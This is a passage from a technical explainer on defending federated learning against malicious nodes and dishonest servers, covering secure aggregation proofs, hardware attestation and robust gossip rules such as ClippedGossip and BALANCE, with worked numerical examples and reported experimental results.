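4. The other server checks the proofs and adds up the encrypted values, which this type of encryption allows without the key.
5. The server with the key decrypts the two totals and divides one by the other.

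In the earlier FLTrust example, nodes A and B had rescaled updates of (3, 4) and (4, 3) and scores of 1 and 0.96. The weighted updates add up to (6.84, 6.88) and the scores to 1.96. Dividing the first sum by the second gives about (3.5, 3.5), the same result as when the server could see everything.

If the two servers collude, they can decrypt every update. The design also gives attackers the reference update, which they can use to build a harmful update with a high score. This does not necessarily break the defence, because in its original tests FLTrust withstood attackers who knew the full system. However, the defence cannot rely on keeping the reference update secret.

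Fan and colleagues report that ByzSFL is about 100 times as fast as existing solutions. It uses Groth16, a proof system with tiny proofs that a server can check very quickly, but making them can be slow. When Lycklama and colleagues compared proof systems on a size limit for 8,192 parameters, a node needed 610 seconds to make a proof with Groth16 and 5.5 seconds with the system that RoFL uses. The Groth16 proof was much smaller, at 0.2 kilobytes compared with about 1,050.

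The encrypted update will also be large, because nodes encrypt each parameter separately. With a common key length of 2,048 bits, each encrypted number takes 512 bytes, so 262,000 parameters would need about 134 megabytes.

### Splitting updates between several servers

Checks take much less computation if several independent servers share the work. In Prio, the system from which EIFFeL took its proofs, each node splits its update into random parts that add up to the original. C might split its update of 1 into 63 for one server and −62 for the other. Each server adds up the parts it received, and the two totals together give the sum of all updates. The servers also check the nodes' proofs together. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report that these proofs are about 1,000 times as fast as general-purpose ones such as Groth16.

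If all the servers combine their parts, they can read every update. One honest server is enough to protect privacy, but in Prio a single dishonest server can still make the checks unreliable.

Finding independent operators is difficult. Lycklama and colleagues heard from companies that had struggled to set up such an arrangement, even with an outside non-profit. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues note that the second operator would have to do as much work as the first, which makes sense only if both want the model. That condition seems easier to meet for hospitals training a model together than for a company training on its users' phones.

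Several servers can also apply rules that compare updates from different nodes, which a proof about a single update cannot do. Krum, for example, needs the distances between updates. BREA, an earlier single-server system, computes these distances from secret shares but reveals them all to the server. The server can then see which nodes have similar updates, and so probably similar data. *PRoVeFL* (2026) has several servers run such rules on encrypted updates and decrypt only masked intermediate results. Its checks cover the whole aggregation, including these rules, and need at least one honest server.

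### Revealing sums of small groups

A single server can instead combine secure aggregation with the bucketing described earlier. It runs secure aggregation within each group, so that it sees only the group averages, and then takes the median of those averages.

The privacy cost is that each update now hides only among the others in its group. In a group of ten, nine members who work with the server can subtract their own updates and reveal the tenth. Smaller groups protect the model better but hide each node less. As with bucketing, the attackers' share of all nodes has to stay below 1/(2*s*) for groups of size *s*, in case each attacker lands in a different group:

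| Nodes per group | Largest share of attackers in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 2 | Just under 25% |
| 10 | Just under 5% |
| 100 | Just under 0.5% |

Bell and colleagues say practical systems add up at least 100 to 10,000 updates at a time to get acceptable accuracy and privacy. With groups of 100, the method works only if attackers make up less than 0.5% of nodes, however large the network. Random grouping helps only a little, because once attackers make up about 0.7% of nodes, more than half the groups will typically contain one.

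Reshuffling the groups every round may reveal more about each node's updates. If a node's updates change slowly, the server can compare sums from groups with different members and narrow down what that node contributed. Permanent groups avoid this, but attackers who share a group can then corrupt it in every round.

Another method uses group sums to train several models, each on a random subset of the nodes, then has the models vote on each answer. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues mention this as a possible addition to EIFFeL. It limits how many models an attacker can influence, but each model learns from less data, and users have to run all of them.

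### When a harmful update has a valid proof

A valid proof shows only that an update satisfies the rule, and a harmful update may satisfy it too. If the limit in the example is 10 and C's honest update is 1, C can submit −10 with a valid proof.

Lycklama and colleagues tested how much damage attackers can do within a limit on the length of updates. They tried backdoors for common inputs, such as ordinary handwritten sevens, and for rare ones, such as sevens with a bar through the stem. The limit stopped both kinds when one attacker acted in a single round. When one attacker took part in every round, the backdoor for common inputs worked less than 10% of the time, but the one for rare inputs worked 50% of the time after 75 rounds on handwritten digits and after 500 rounds on CIFAR-10.

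Attackers can also turn common inputs into rare ones by adding a small pattern of pixels to ordinary images. This raised the attack's success rate by more than 85 percentage points on digits and 25 on CIFAR-10.

Lycklama and colleagues conclude that size limits are still valuable in practice, because an attacker is unlikely to be selected round after round from hundreds of thousands of devices. This argument works well for phones, but not for a few hospitals or banks that take part in every round.

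Proving that a node ran the agreed training program would not solve the problem either, because an attacker can run that program on wrongly labelled examples. For the backdoors with rare inputs, attackers who did this were at least half as successful as those who manipulated their updates directly.

More detailed rules give attackers fewer options. *ZK-HybridFL* (2026) has a node prove what loss its model achieved on private test data, without revealing the model or the data, which comes closer to checking whether an update is useful. But the proof shows only that the loss was calculated correctly, not that the test data were representative. A node that chooses its own data could pick examples that its model handles well.

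Practical systems also favour proofs of simple statements because complex ones require too much computation from nodes, according to *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026). *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) has the server prove instead that it measured each update's cosine similarity, excluded updates that failed a threshold and weighted the rest correctly. Outsiders can check the proof without seeing the updates, but the server has to read them all.

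## Verifying the server and the training code

Screening protects a model only if the server carries it out. If the server skips the filter in the five-node example, the −10 distorts the new parameter value. The honest nodes receive only that value, so they cannot tell whether the server applied the filter.

An intruder might control the server, or the operator might skip slow checks to save money. The server can drop honest updates and report the nodes that sent them as offline, or it can equivocate by sending a sound model to most nodes and a backdoored one to the rest. If nodes vote on each new model, as in BaFFLe, the server could send the sound model to the voters and the backdoored one to everyone else.

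### Comparing the models that nodes received

Nodes can detect equivocation by comparing hashes. The server signs the round number and the hash of the model it sends. Each node checks the hash, adds its own signature and shares the result with the others. Two different hashes signed by the server for the same round prove that it equivocated. A node cannot frame an honest server because it cannot forge the server's signature.

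The server can relay these messages between nodes but cannot alter them. It can still withhold some, so nodes should treat missing hashes as a warning. With a 32-byte hash and two 64-byte signatures per node, a comparison among 100 nodes uses about 16 kilobytes of data for each node. A million phones cannot all compare hashes with each other, but the server can publish one hash per round in a public log for each phone to check its model against.

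Matching hashes show only that everyone received the same model. The server may have computed it wrongly.

### Checking the sum

VerifyNet (2020) and VeriFL (2021) were early systems that let nodes check the server's addition. VeriFL uses a hash that preserves sums, so anyone can combine the hashes of the individual updates into the hash of their total. Liao, Li and Wang (2026) point out in *EIFL* that both systems depend on information that the nodes agree on in advance and hide from the server. If that information leaks, the server may be able to forge a result.

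A simple check with a secret vector shows why. Suppose three nodes agree on the vector (4, 7). Each node computes the inner product of this vector and its own update, the same multiply-and-add step as in cosine similarity:

| Node | Update | Inner product with (4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 18 |
| B | (3, 1) | 19 |
| C | (2, 2) | 22 |
| Sum | (6, 5) | 59 |

The inner product of the correct total with the vector (4, 7) equals the sum of the nodes' inner products, which is 59 in this example. If the server returns (6, 6) instead of the correct total (6, 5), the inner product is 66, and the nodes detect the error. But a server that knows the vector can add (7, −4) to the correct total without changing the inner product, because 4 × 7 − 7 × 4 = 0. The false total (13, 1) therefore also gives 59 and passes the check.

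EIFL avoids the secret by choosing the vector after the server has fixed its answer:

1. Each node masks its update, as in ordinary secure aggregation, then signs it and sends it to the server.
2. The server adds up the masked updates and returns the total, which still contains the masks.
3. Each node computes the hash of this total and uses it as a seed to generate the vector. All nodes get the same vector if they received the same total.
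4. Each node sends the inner product of the vector and its own update, also masked and signed. The server forwards these to everyone.
5. The nodes exchange the encrypted information they need to remove the masks. They then check that the inner product of the total matches the sum of the others.

Any change to the total changes the hash and therefore the vector, so the server cannot prepare a harmless-looking addition such as (7, −4). Sending different totals to different nodes (equivocation) also fails, because the nodes then generate different vectors and their inner products no longer match.

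With 100 nodes and 100,000 parameters, the check took about 0.12 of the 8.8 seconds that each node spent computing, and used about 8 kilobytes of data. This amount of data grows with the number of nodes but not with the size of the model. Dropouts require more data, because if a node sends its update but disappears before step 4, the server has to send that node's whole masked update to all the others so that they can subtract it. In training tests, accuracy was 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points lower than with plain averaging, mainly because EIFL rounds the numbers to 16 bits.

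EIFL also hides the total from the server, which suits companies that do not want the server's operator to have their model. The nodes then have to test the new model before release, because the server cannot.

Liao and colleagues assume that no node helps the server. Suppose the server returns a false total of (6, 6) and the new vector is (3, 8). The honest inner products add up to 58, but the false total gives 66. If node C works with the server, it can report 8 more than its true value, and the check passes.

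The check also covers only the updates that the server reports receiving. A dishonest server can exclude B by reporting it as offline and adding up the other updates correctly. B can detect this, but the other nodes cannot tell whether B's report or the server's is false. A signed receipt for every update would give B proof that the server received it, although a dishonest server could withhold the receipt and claim a network failure.

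### Proving that the server ran the screening rule

A correct sum does not help if it includes updates that the server should have removed. Han, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, therefore have the server produce a zero-knowledge proof that it applied the agreed rule. Their system, CustodianFL, screens in two stages:

1. The server computes the cosine similarity between each node's model and two references: the previous global model and the node's own earlier model. If all the similarities are above a threshold, it accepts every node.
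2. Otherwise, it measures how far each node's model is from the previous global model. It computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of these distances, and removes every node whose distance is above μ + λσ.

Stage 2 is called the "3σ rule" after the usual choice of λ = 3, but Han and colleagues got the best results with λ = 0.5. A lower λ lowers the distance limit, so the server removes more nodes. For example, if six honest nodes are at distance 1 and four attackers at distance 5, the mean is 2.6 and the standard deviation about 2.1. With λ = 3, the limit is 8.8 and the server removes nobody, while with λ = 0.5 the limit is 3.6 and it removes all four attackers. The low limit is risky when nobody attacks. If honest distances follow a bell curve, about 31% of them exceed it, so after a false alarm in stage 1 the server could discard almost a third of its honest updates.

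Each proof is 128 bytes long, and a node can check it in 3 milliseconds. Making a proof took the server 33 seconds for a small image network and 100 seconds for a larger one, on a machine with 16 processor cores. These times cover only one layer of each network, which in the small network has 7,936 of the 1.2 million parameters. An attacker who knows which layer the server examines could put the harmful changes in another layer. Han and colleagues have a version for such attackers that compares whole models, but their proving times are for the single layer. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, proving the whole small network would take more than 80 minutes per round.

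A larger gap is that the design does not tie the proof to the updates that nodes sent. A dishonest server could run the rule on ten invented, harmless updates and produce a valid proof. To prevent this, each node could publish a commitment to its update. The proof would then have to cover all the commitments, and each node would check that its own was among them. This would make the proofs even slower.

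### Protected hardware and attestation

Protected hardware replaces the slow proof with a signed report from a processor. On an ordinary computer, an administrator can read the memory and change any program. Some processors offer a trusted execution environment, an area that even the administrator and the operating system cannot read or alter. The processor encrypts this area's memory and controls access to it. Each chip has its own secret signing key, and the manufacturer certifies the matching public key.

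Attestation uses this key to show someone elsewhere which program is running:

1. The processor computes the hash of the first program that it loads into the protected area. That program computes the hash of the next one before starting it, and so on up to the main application.
2. The application creates a pair of encryption keys inside the protected area.
3. The chip signs a report that contains the hashes and the application's public key.
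4. The remote device checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved programs. If they match, it encrypts its data with the public key from the report.

The report has to include the public key. Otherwise, an operator could present a genuine report from a protected machine and then have the device encrypt its data for an unprotected one. An approved program may still behave badly with the wrong settings, so in the system that *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes, devices also check the program's startup parameters.

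A hash identifies a program but does not show what the program does. To find out, someone has to read the source code, build the program from it and check that the two hashes match. This works only if building the same source code always produces exactly the same file.

### Google's confidential federated computations

Google's system uses a program called the ledger, which runs in protected hardware and holds the decryption keys. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, describe how an update passes through it:

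1. A phone receives a training task and an access policy, which lists the programs that may process its update and how often each may do so.
2. The phone trains and then checks the policy and the ledger's attestation. If both are acceptable, it encrypts its update and binds the policy to it so that nobody can substitute another.
3. The server stores the encrypted update on ordinary machines and later starts an aggregation program in protected hardware.
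4. The aggregation program asks the ledger for the keys. The ledger checks the program's attestation against the policy and counts how often it has already used the data.
5. The program decrypts and combines the updates. It releases only what the policy allows, such as a total with random noise.

The limit on repeated use prevents an operator from averaging out the noise. Averaging 100 runs of the same calculation, each with fresh noise, would leave only a tenth of the noise. Restarting the ledger does not get around the limit, because a restart also destroys the keys needed to read the stored updates. Google runs several copies of the ledger so that a single crash does not make all the updates unreadable.

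Outsiders can inspect the permitted code in two ways. Each phone records the attestation and policy it accepted, so its owner can look them up, but the operator might have sent other phones something different. Google therefore also signs every approved ledger program and policy and publishes the signatures in Rekor, a public log run by an independent non-profit organisation. Anyone can detect whether an entry has been removed or altered. Phones reject programs and policies that lack proof of an entry, so someone who watches the log can list every program that might process a phone's data. They can then read the source code, build each program and compare the hashes.

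The log exposes a harmful program but does not stop it, so the protection depends on somebody checking the log. Phones could also require an independent auditor's signature, but as of March 2025, Google's production system did not use this option.

Google first used the system to find new words for Gboard. In *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025) report that it found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, while the previous method took weeks. They planned to use it next to train Gboard's models.

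The method's main purpose is privacy, but it could also show nodes that the server ran an agreed screening rule. The operator would include the rule in the aggregation program, and the policy would name that program's hash. Eichner and colleagues report that protected hardware slows calculations only slightly but noticeably slows moving large amounts of data in and out. They also found very limited support for it on the graphics chips that most machine learning uses.

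However, ordinary software outside the protected area chooses which encrypted updates to pass in, so the operator can still leave out honest nodes or add fake ones. In that case, the noise protects people's privacy but not the model.

Phones can also upload encrypted training examples and let programs in the protected hardware do the training. Daly and colleagues see this as a way to train large language models, which are too big for phones. It would also stop an attacker from sending an arbitrary update, because each node would supply only examples.

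### Recording how a node trains

When nodes do the training themselves, the server can ask them for attestation. An ordinary attestation report shows which program a device loaded, but an attacker may exploit a flaw to change the program's behaviour while it runs. In *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) present Sentinel, which they designed to detect such changes on drones, marine sensors and other exposed devices.

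The developer first adds recording instructions to the training program. Each round then works like this:

1. The server sends the global model and a fresh random number.
2. The node trains outside the protected area. A recorder inside it logs the program's control flow, meaning its jumps, function calls and returns. It also tracks important variables. The learning rate, batch size and loaded data must not change, and the weights may change only through the proper training step.
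3. The recorder signs the logs, the update and the random number. The random number prevents the node from reusing an old report.
4. The server compares the logs with the expected behaviour and discards the update if they differ.

Zhang and colleagues tested Sentinel with 100 simulated nodes and two kinds of backdoor attack. One redirected the program to a malicious training step, and the other replaced the finished update in memory. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 when each node had images from only half of the classes.

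| Defence | Redirected program: accuracy | Redirected program: attack success | Replaced update: accuracy | Replaced update: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 63.5% | 38.5% | 63.2% | 67.8% |
| Krum | 45.0% | 99.9% | 45.5% | 99.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 63.0% | 59.5% | 63.0% | 93.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 63.0% | 44.0% | 62.8% | 69.0% |
| Bulyan | 62.5% | 76.0% | 62.0% | 95.0% |
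| FLTrust | 64.0% | 28.3% | 63.2% | 26.5% |
| Sentinel | 64.5% | 0% | 63.0% | 0% |

Both attacks break the rules that Sentinel checks, which makes its 0% less surprising. The attackers also used a method designed to defeat Krum, which helps explain why Krum did worse than plain averaging. Sentinel's advantage was smaller when attackers only tried to reduce accuracy. On heterogeneous data, its accuracy was 0.7 to 3.5 percentage points higher than FLTrust's.

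On Raspberry Pi computers, recording slowed training by 9% to 20% and increased memory use by less than 1%. The server checked each report in 2 to 6 milliseconds. Report size may become a problem, since it roughly doubled when the number of training examples doubled. The largest report was 119 kilobytes, for one pass over 256 examples. At that rate, five passes over 10,000 examples would produce about 23 megabytes.

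### Scoring nodes before they train

SHeRAA-FL, a system for classifying network traffic, uses a cheaper form of attestation based on the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in many ordinary computers (Ariffin et al., 2025, *Mitigating adversarial attacks in federated learning based network traffic classification applications*). The chip stores keys and hashes but does not protect a program while it runs.

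Before training begins, the server gives each node a trust score. A node gets 15 points for an unmodified training program, 5 for showing no sign of a backdoor in its data, and up to 10 for the quality of a test model trained on that data. It can get more points for running few programs or having few open network ports. If the training program has been altered, the node must hand its data to a trusted machine in the same organisation or leave. During training, nodes with low scores share only 20% of the weight. The system also tries several aggregation rules in the second round and keeps the most accurate one.

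When four of the six nodes were attackers using wrong labels, SHeRAA-FL's accuracy was 86%, compared with 91% without an attack. Krum's accuracy fell to 0.4%, but Krum relies on an honest majority, so it could not be expected to work here. With two attackers, accuracy was 91% for SHeRAA-FL and 89% for Krum. SHeRAA-FL also stopped all five attempts to plant a backdoor with four attackers, while Krum stopped one. Five attempts are too few to establish that such attacks never succeed against SHeRAA-FL.

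Training with SHeRAA-FL took 25% to 28% longer than with the other methods and used 19% to 35% more memory. All six nodes ran on one computer with a simulated security chip, so the experiment tested the scoring and aggregation but not the hardware protection. Sentinel has stronger evidence for hardware protection because it includes measurements on real devices. Sentinel can also detect changes during training that SHeRAA-FL's earlier checks would miss.

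### False data, unsuitable devices and broken hardware

Zhang and colleagues present Sentinel as a defence against both false data and manipulated updates, but it can detect changes to the data only after the program has loaded them. A node that runs the approved program on wrongly labelled examples, or with a misleading object in front of its camera, therefore gets a valid report. Proofs of correct training have the same weakness. SHeRAA-FL examines the data, but its pattern search and test model are statistical checks that can miss a subtle attack. A server that requires attestation therefore still needs screening and robust aggregation.

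Many nodes also lack suitable hardware. Eichner and colleagues use attestation only on the server because phone apps can rarely use a trusted execution environment. Requiring attestation from every node would exclude owners of older or cheaper devices, and the model would learn less from their data. The operator could instead accept updates without attestation but give them less weight, which leaves attackers some influence.

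Attestation is also only as reliable as the hardware behind it, because anyone who extracts a chip's signing key can forge a report for any program. Eichner and colleagues do not claim that their system resists physical attacks, processor flaws, or side channels (clues such as timing and patterns of memory access). They thought physical attacks would require very high sophistication. In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that broke this kind of hardware's protections.

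The people with the easiest physical access are often the ones attestation is supposed to check, such as a data centre operator or node owner. Sentinel does not directly defend against physical attacks either. This is a serious weakness in the military settings it was designed for, because an opponent may capture the devices.

According to sysdesign-wiki's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (2026), Google's analytics service has since added secure aggregation inside the protected hardware, so an attacker has to break both to read one person's data. Secure aggregation protects privacy but does not show that the server ran the right program. If the hardware fails, nodes need a check that does not depend on it, such as EIFL's.

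## Training networks without a central server

Some federated networks have no server, so each node combines models itself and decides which neighbours to trust. No single operator can then alter the model for everyone, but each node has much less information than a server would.

### Averaging with neighbours

In gossip training, a node first trains its model on its own data. It then exchanges models with its neighbours and takes a weighted average:

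new *x*ᵢ = Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ × *x*ⱼ

Here *x*ⱼ is node *j*'s model after training, and *W*ᵢⱼ is the weight that node *i* gives it. The sum includes node *i*'s own model, the weights add up to 1, and nodes not connected to node *i* have a weight of 0. Nodes exchange whole models because they start each round from slightly different ones.

Suppose seven nodes, A to G, form a ring. Their model has one parameter, and each node gives a weight of one third to itself and to each of its two neighbours. To keep the example simple, the nodes only average and do not train. All of them hold the value 10 when A changes its own value to −17 and then goes back to following the procedure:

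| Round | A | B and G | C and F | D and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −17 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Eventually | 6.14 | 6.14 | 6.14 | 6.14 |

The manipulation reaches A's neighbours in the first round and the far side of the ring in the third. All nodes end up at the mean of the starting values. If A instead sends −17 in every round, then after three rounds B and G are at −4, C and F at 5, and D and E at 9. Without training to counteract this, all the honest nodes would eventually reach −17.

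If all seven nodes were connected to each other and used equal weights, the one-time change would bring them all to 6.14 in a single round. In a ring of 70 nodes, the change would take 35 rounds just to reach the farthest node. The spectral gap, γ, measures how the connections affect the speed of averaging. Each round multiplies the nodes' overall distance from their common mean by at most 1 − γ. The gap is 1 for a fully connected network with equal weights and 0 for a network in separate pieces. It is about 0.25 for the ring of seven and 0.003 for the ring of 70, where the most persistent differences take about 260 rounds to halve. Sparse connections therefore slow the spread of both a manipulated update and the honest models that could correct it.

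### Contradictory messages and isolated nodes

A server can compare all the updates in a round, but B receives models only from A and C, so one attacker among the seven nodes supplies half of what B receives. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* that what matters is δ, the total weight that Byzantine neighbours have in an honest node's average, and not the share of Byzantine nodes in the whole network. In the ring, δ is one third for B and zero for D. A single Byzantine node linked to all the others could influence each of them directly.

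A Byzantine node can also equivocate, meaning it sends different values to different neighbors. If A sends −17 to B and 37 to G, B moves to 1 and G to 19. The honest nodes' mean is still 10, so checking the average would not reveal the attack. B and G also cannot directly compare what they received, because they are not linked.

He and colleagues designed an attack, called dissensus, that uses such messages to keep honest nodes from agreeing. Suppose an honest node holds 4, its honest neighbour holds 10, and its other neighbour is malicious. If the node weights all three values equally, the attacker can send −2, which makes the average (4 + 10 − 2) / 3 = 4 and leaves the node where it was. A lower number would move the node further from its honest neighbour. The attacker can send each of its neighbours a different number, calculated to cancel the influence of that neighbour's honest connections.

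Attackers can also separate honest nodes completely. In a ring, two attackers who are not next to each other split the honest nodes into two groups that can communicate only through them. Local defences therefore need every honest node to be able to reach the others through honest nodes alone. Otherwise, no defence can reliably train on all the honest data. Some earlier methods had much stricter requirements, such as an honest majority among every honest node's neighbours.

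Even a connected network may have too few links. He and colleagues prove this with two groups of nodes, here with ten in each. Within a group, all nodes are connected. One link joins the groups, and a Byzantine node has one link to each. The nodes hold values of 0 or 1 and want to agree on the mean. All nodes in the first group hold 0, and there are two possible situations:

- The second group also holds 0, but the Byzantine node pretends to lead to another group of ten that holds 1. The true mean is 0.
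- The second group holds 1, and the Byzantine node pretends to lead to a group that holds 0. The true mean is 0.5.

The first group receives the same messages in both situations, so any answer it chooses is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. The attacker needs only two of the network's 93 links. A list of certified nodes would expose the invented group, but He and colleagues consider it unrealistic for every node in such a network to know every other node's identity.

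### ClippedGossip: limiting each neighbour's pull

He and colleagues' defence applies centred clipping at every node, with the node's own model as the centre:

new *x*ᵢ = Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ × (*x*ᵢ + clip(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, τᵢ))

If the difference between the two models is longer than τᵢ, the clip function shortens it to τᵢ. In the ring, suppose every τᵢ is 3. When A sends −17, B shortens the difference from −27 to −3 and moves from 10 to 9, rather than to 1. If A sends 37 to G, G moves only to 11.

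Nodes also use momentum, as in the earlier work on centred clipping. He and colleagues prove that one round of clipped averaging multiplies the typical distance between honest nodes by at most

1 − γ + *c*√δ

where *c* is a constant, δ is the largest Byzantine weight at any honest node, and γ is the spectral gap of the honest nodes alone. If *c*√δ is larger than γ, the guarantee no longer ensures that honest nodes move closer together. The error that remains after training is on the order of δζ²/γ², where ζ² measures how much the honest nodes' gradients differ because of their data. Halving the attackers' weight halves this error, while doubling the spectral gap reduces it to a quarter. He and colleagues therefore recommend adding random links to the network.

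The paper gives a spectral gap of 0.35 with 10% attackers as an example of safe conditions. The ring of seven nodes is far from meeting them. Without the attacker, A, the six honest nodes form a line with a spectral gap of 0.09, and the node at each end of the line gives A a weight of 33%.

The proof also requires a suitable clipping radius for each node. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) argues that the method breaks the assumption that nodes do not know which others are honest. In practice, a node can set the radius from its distances to its closest neighbours, which He and colleagues report worked well in all their experiments.

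He and colleagues ran one experiment without attackers, in which a single link joined two tightly connected groups of nodes. One group had images of the digits 0 to 4, and the other had 5 to 9. They compared ClippedGossip with the geometric median, the trimmed mean and UBAR, a rule that keeps neighbours whose models are close to the node's own and perform well on its data. With the other three rules, models in the first group reached only about 50% accuracy, because the node at the link received one model from the other group and treated it as an outlier. ClippedGossip shortened the difference between that model and the node's own but still used it in every round, and it matched plain averaging. A second link between the groups sped up plain averaging and ClippedGossip, but the other rules stayed at 50% until they also added bucketing.

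In two better-connected networks with nine or ten honest nodes and two attackers, ClippedGossip did best against all the attacks tested, followed by the geometric median. When He and colleagues gave dissensus attackers more weight in the two-group network, the model became much worse. At high weights, averaging the models within each group gave a better model than averaging across both groups, which suggests that the groups had settled on different solutions.

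### BALANCE: accepting only similar models

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, reject distant models instead of shortening the difference. In their method, BALANCE, node *i* accepts a neighbour's model *w*ⱼ only if

‖*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ‖ ≤ *r* × *e*^(−κ*t*/*T*) × ‖*w*ᵢ‖

Here *t* is the current round and *T* the total number of rounds. The setting *r* fixes the limit at the start, and κ controls how quickly it falls, since honest models should become more alike as training settles. The node then combines its own model with the mean of the models it accepted:

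new *w*ᵢ = α*w*ᵢ + (1 − α) × (mean of accepted models)

Fang and colleagues set *r* to 0.3, κ to 1 and α to 0.5. If a node's own model is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the largest distance the node accepts falls from 1.5 at the start of training to 0.55 at the end. A neighbour's model of (3.6, 4.8) is at distance 1, so the node accepts it early on and moves to (3.3, 4.4) if it accepts no other. The node would reject a model at the same relative distance after about 40% of the rounds. The test does not require the number of malicious neighbours, and the node sends no more data than in plain gossip.

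Fang and colleagues prove that each honest node's model ends up near a point where the loss is flat. The proof assumes that the honest nodes draw their data from the same source, and "near" can be very loose. The bound on the squared gradient includes the term

4*r*ρψ(1 − α) / η

where ρ is the largest possible length of the gradient, ψ the largest length of the model, and η the learning rate. With the settings for handwritten digits, this term equals 2,000ρψ. The squared gradient can never exceed ρ² anyway, so the bound is informative only if gradients can be more than 2,000 times as long as the model. The case for BALANCE therefore depends on its experiments.

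The main experiments used 20 nodes, four of them malicious, and each node had ten neighbours. About 80% of each node's data came from one class. The table gives results for handwritten digits at the worst-affected honest node. The trim attack was originally designed against the trimmed mean, and the adaptive attack against BALANCE.

| Rule at each node | Error, no attack | Error, trim attack | Error, adaptive attack | Backdoor success |
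|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 10% | 91% | 90% | 100% |
| Krum | 10% | 15% | 14% | 1% |
| Trimmed mean | 11% | 81% | 87% | 72% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 14% | 63% | 66% | 1% |
| FLTrust, with the node's own model as reference | 10% | 88% | 10% | 73% |
| UBAR | 14% | 14% | 14% | 1% |
| Self-centred clipping | 10% | 91% | 91% | 1% |
| BALANCE | 10% | 11% | 11% | 1% |

A node that trained alone had an error of up to 29%, so cooperation was still worthwhile with BALANCE but harmful with several other rules. UBAR resisted the attacks in the table, but its error rose to 90% when attackers corrupted the features of their training data. Krum, the trimmed mean and UBAR had an advantage in these tests because each node knew what share of its neighbours was malicious.

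The 91% error for self-centred clipping, an earlier name for ClippedGossip, may not contradict He and colleagues' results, because the two papers describe the rule differently. Fang and colleagues write that a node shortens a neighbour's model until it is no longer than the node's own, while ClippedGossip shortens the difference between the two models to within a set radius. If a node holds 10 and an attacker sends −10, the first rule leaves the −10 unchanged because both values have the same length. ClippedGossip with a radius of 3 would limit the attacker's pull to 3. If Fang and colleagues' code followed their description, their test did not measure ClippedGossip as He and colleagues define it.

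On clothing images, backdoor attacks succeeded against two of the rules without raising the error. With FLTrust, the highest error at any honest node was 19% with or without the attack, but the backdoor worked 99% of the time. With LEARN, which applies the trimmed mean over several exchanges per round, the error was 23% in both cases and the backdoor worked 90% of the time. BALANCE reduced the backdoor's success rate to 2%.

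When unreliable connections gave each node a 20% chance of dropping out of a round, BALANCE's error on digits was at most 12%, while Krum's reached 90% under several attacks. When each node's data covered only three of the ten digits, BALANCE's error was at most 14%, while the coordinate-wise median had an error of 56% even without an attack.

Fang and colleagues tested twelve network layouts, but none had two groups with different data joined by a single link. That layout could be the hardest for BALANCE. A node that rejects the only model it receives from the other group learns nothing from that group, and rejection becomes more likely as training continues because BALANCE lowers its limit on how much models may differ. ClippedGossip always uses some of the difference between models, which helps honest groups learn from each other but also lets attackers shift a node's model slightly in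 every round.

### Making everyone receive the same message

Neither defence detects equivocation. They only limit how much each version can do. Nodes can detect it with reliable broadcast, which ensures that a message received by one honest node eventually reaches all the others. The simplest version works like this:

1. The sender signs its message, including the round number.
2. Every node that receives a new message passes it on to all the others.
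3. If a node receives two different messages with the same sender's signature for the same purpose and round, it forwards both as proof of equivocation.

In the ring, A could still send different models to B and G. But if A has to broadcast a signed hash of its model, B and G can each check the model they received against the hash. If A signed two conflicting hashes, honest nodes would pass both around the ring, which would expose A. Attackers can block this evidence if they cut the honest nodes off from each other.

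If *n* nodes each broadcast *b* bits and every node passes on every message, each node transfers about *n*²*b* bits. With 100 nodes and 32-byte hashes, this is about 317 kilobytes per node, which is manageable. With 10-megabyte models, it would be 99 gigabytes. Nodes therefore broadcast only the hashes and send the models directly. GossipSub, a protocol for spreading messages, reduces each node's traffic to the order of *nb* bits by having it forward a message to only a few chosen neighbours. With eight neighbours, the 317 kilobytes would fall to about 26, not counting signatures.

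### Sharing the aggregation and checking random work

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, use broadcast hashes to catch cheats and ban them. Their method requires every node to have all the training data and to be able to contact every other node. This makes it unsuitable for hospital records but practical for groups that want to share the cost of training on public data. One step works like this:

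1. Each node computes a gradient on a batch of examples that a public random seed determines.
2. It cuts the gradient into *n* pieces, one for each node, and broadcasts a hash of every piece. It then sends the first piece to the first node, the second to the second, and so on.
3. Each node combines the pieces it received with centred clipping, broadcasts a hash of the result and sends the result to everyone.
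4. The nodes jointly generate a random number that no single node can predict or control.
5. They use it to check the aggregation and to choose *m* validators and *m* nodes to check. Each validator recomputes one node's gradient instead of calculating its own for the next step.
6. If a validator reports a discrepancy, all nodes repeat the calculation and compare it with the hashes. They ban the node that cheated or, if the accusation was false, the accuser.

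Each node combines only one piece, so it transfers about as much data as in ordinary distributed training, plus an amount that grows with *n*², where *n* is the number of nodes. With 16 nodes, *n*² is only 256, while a large model has millions of parameters.

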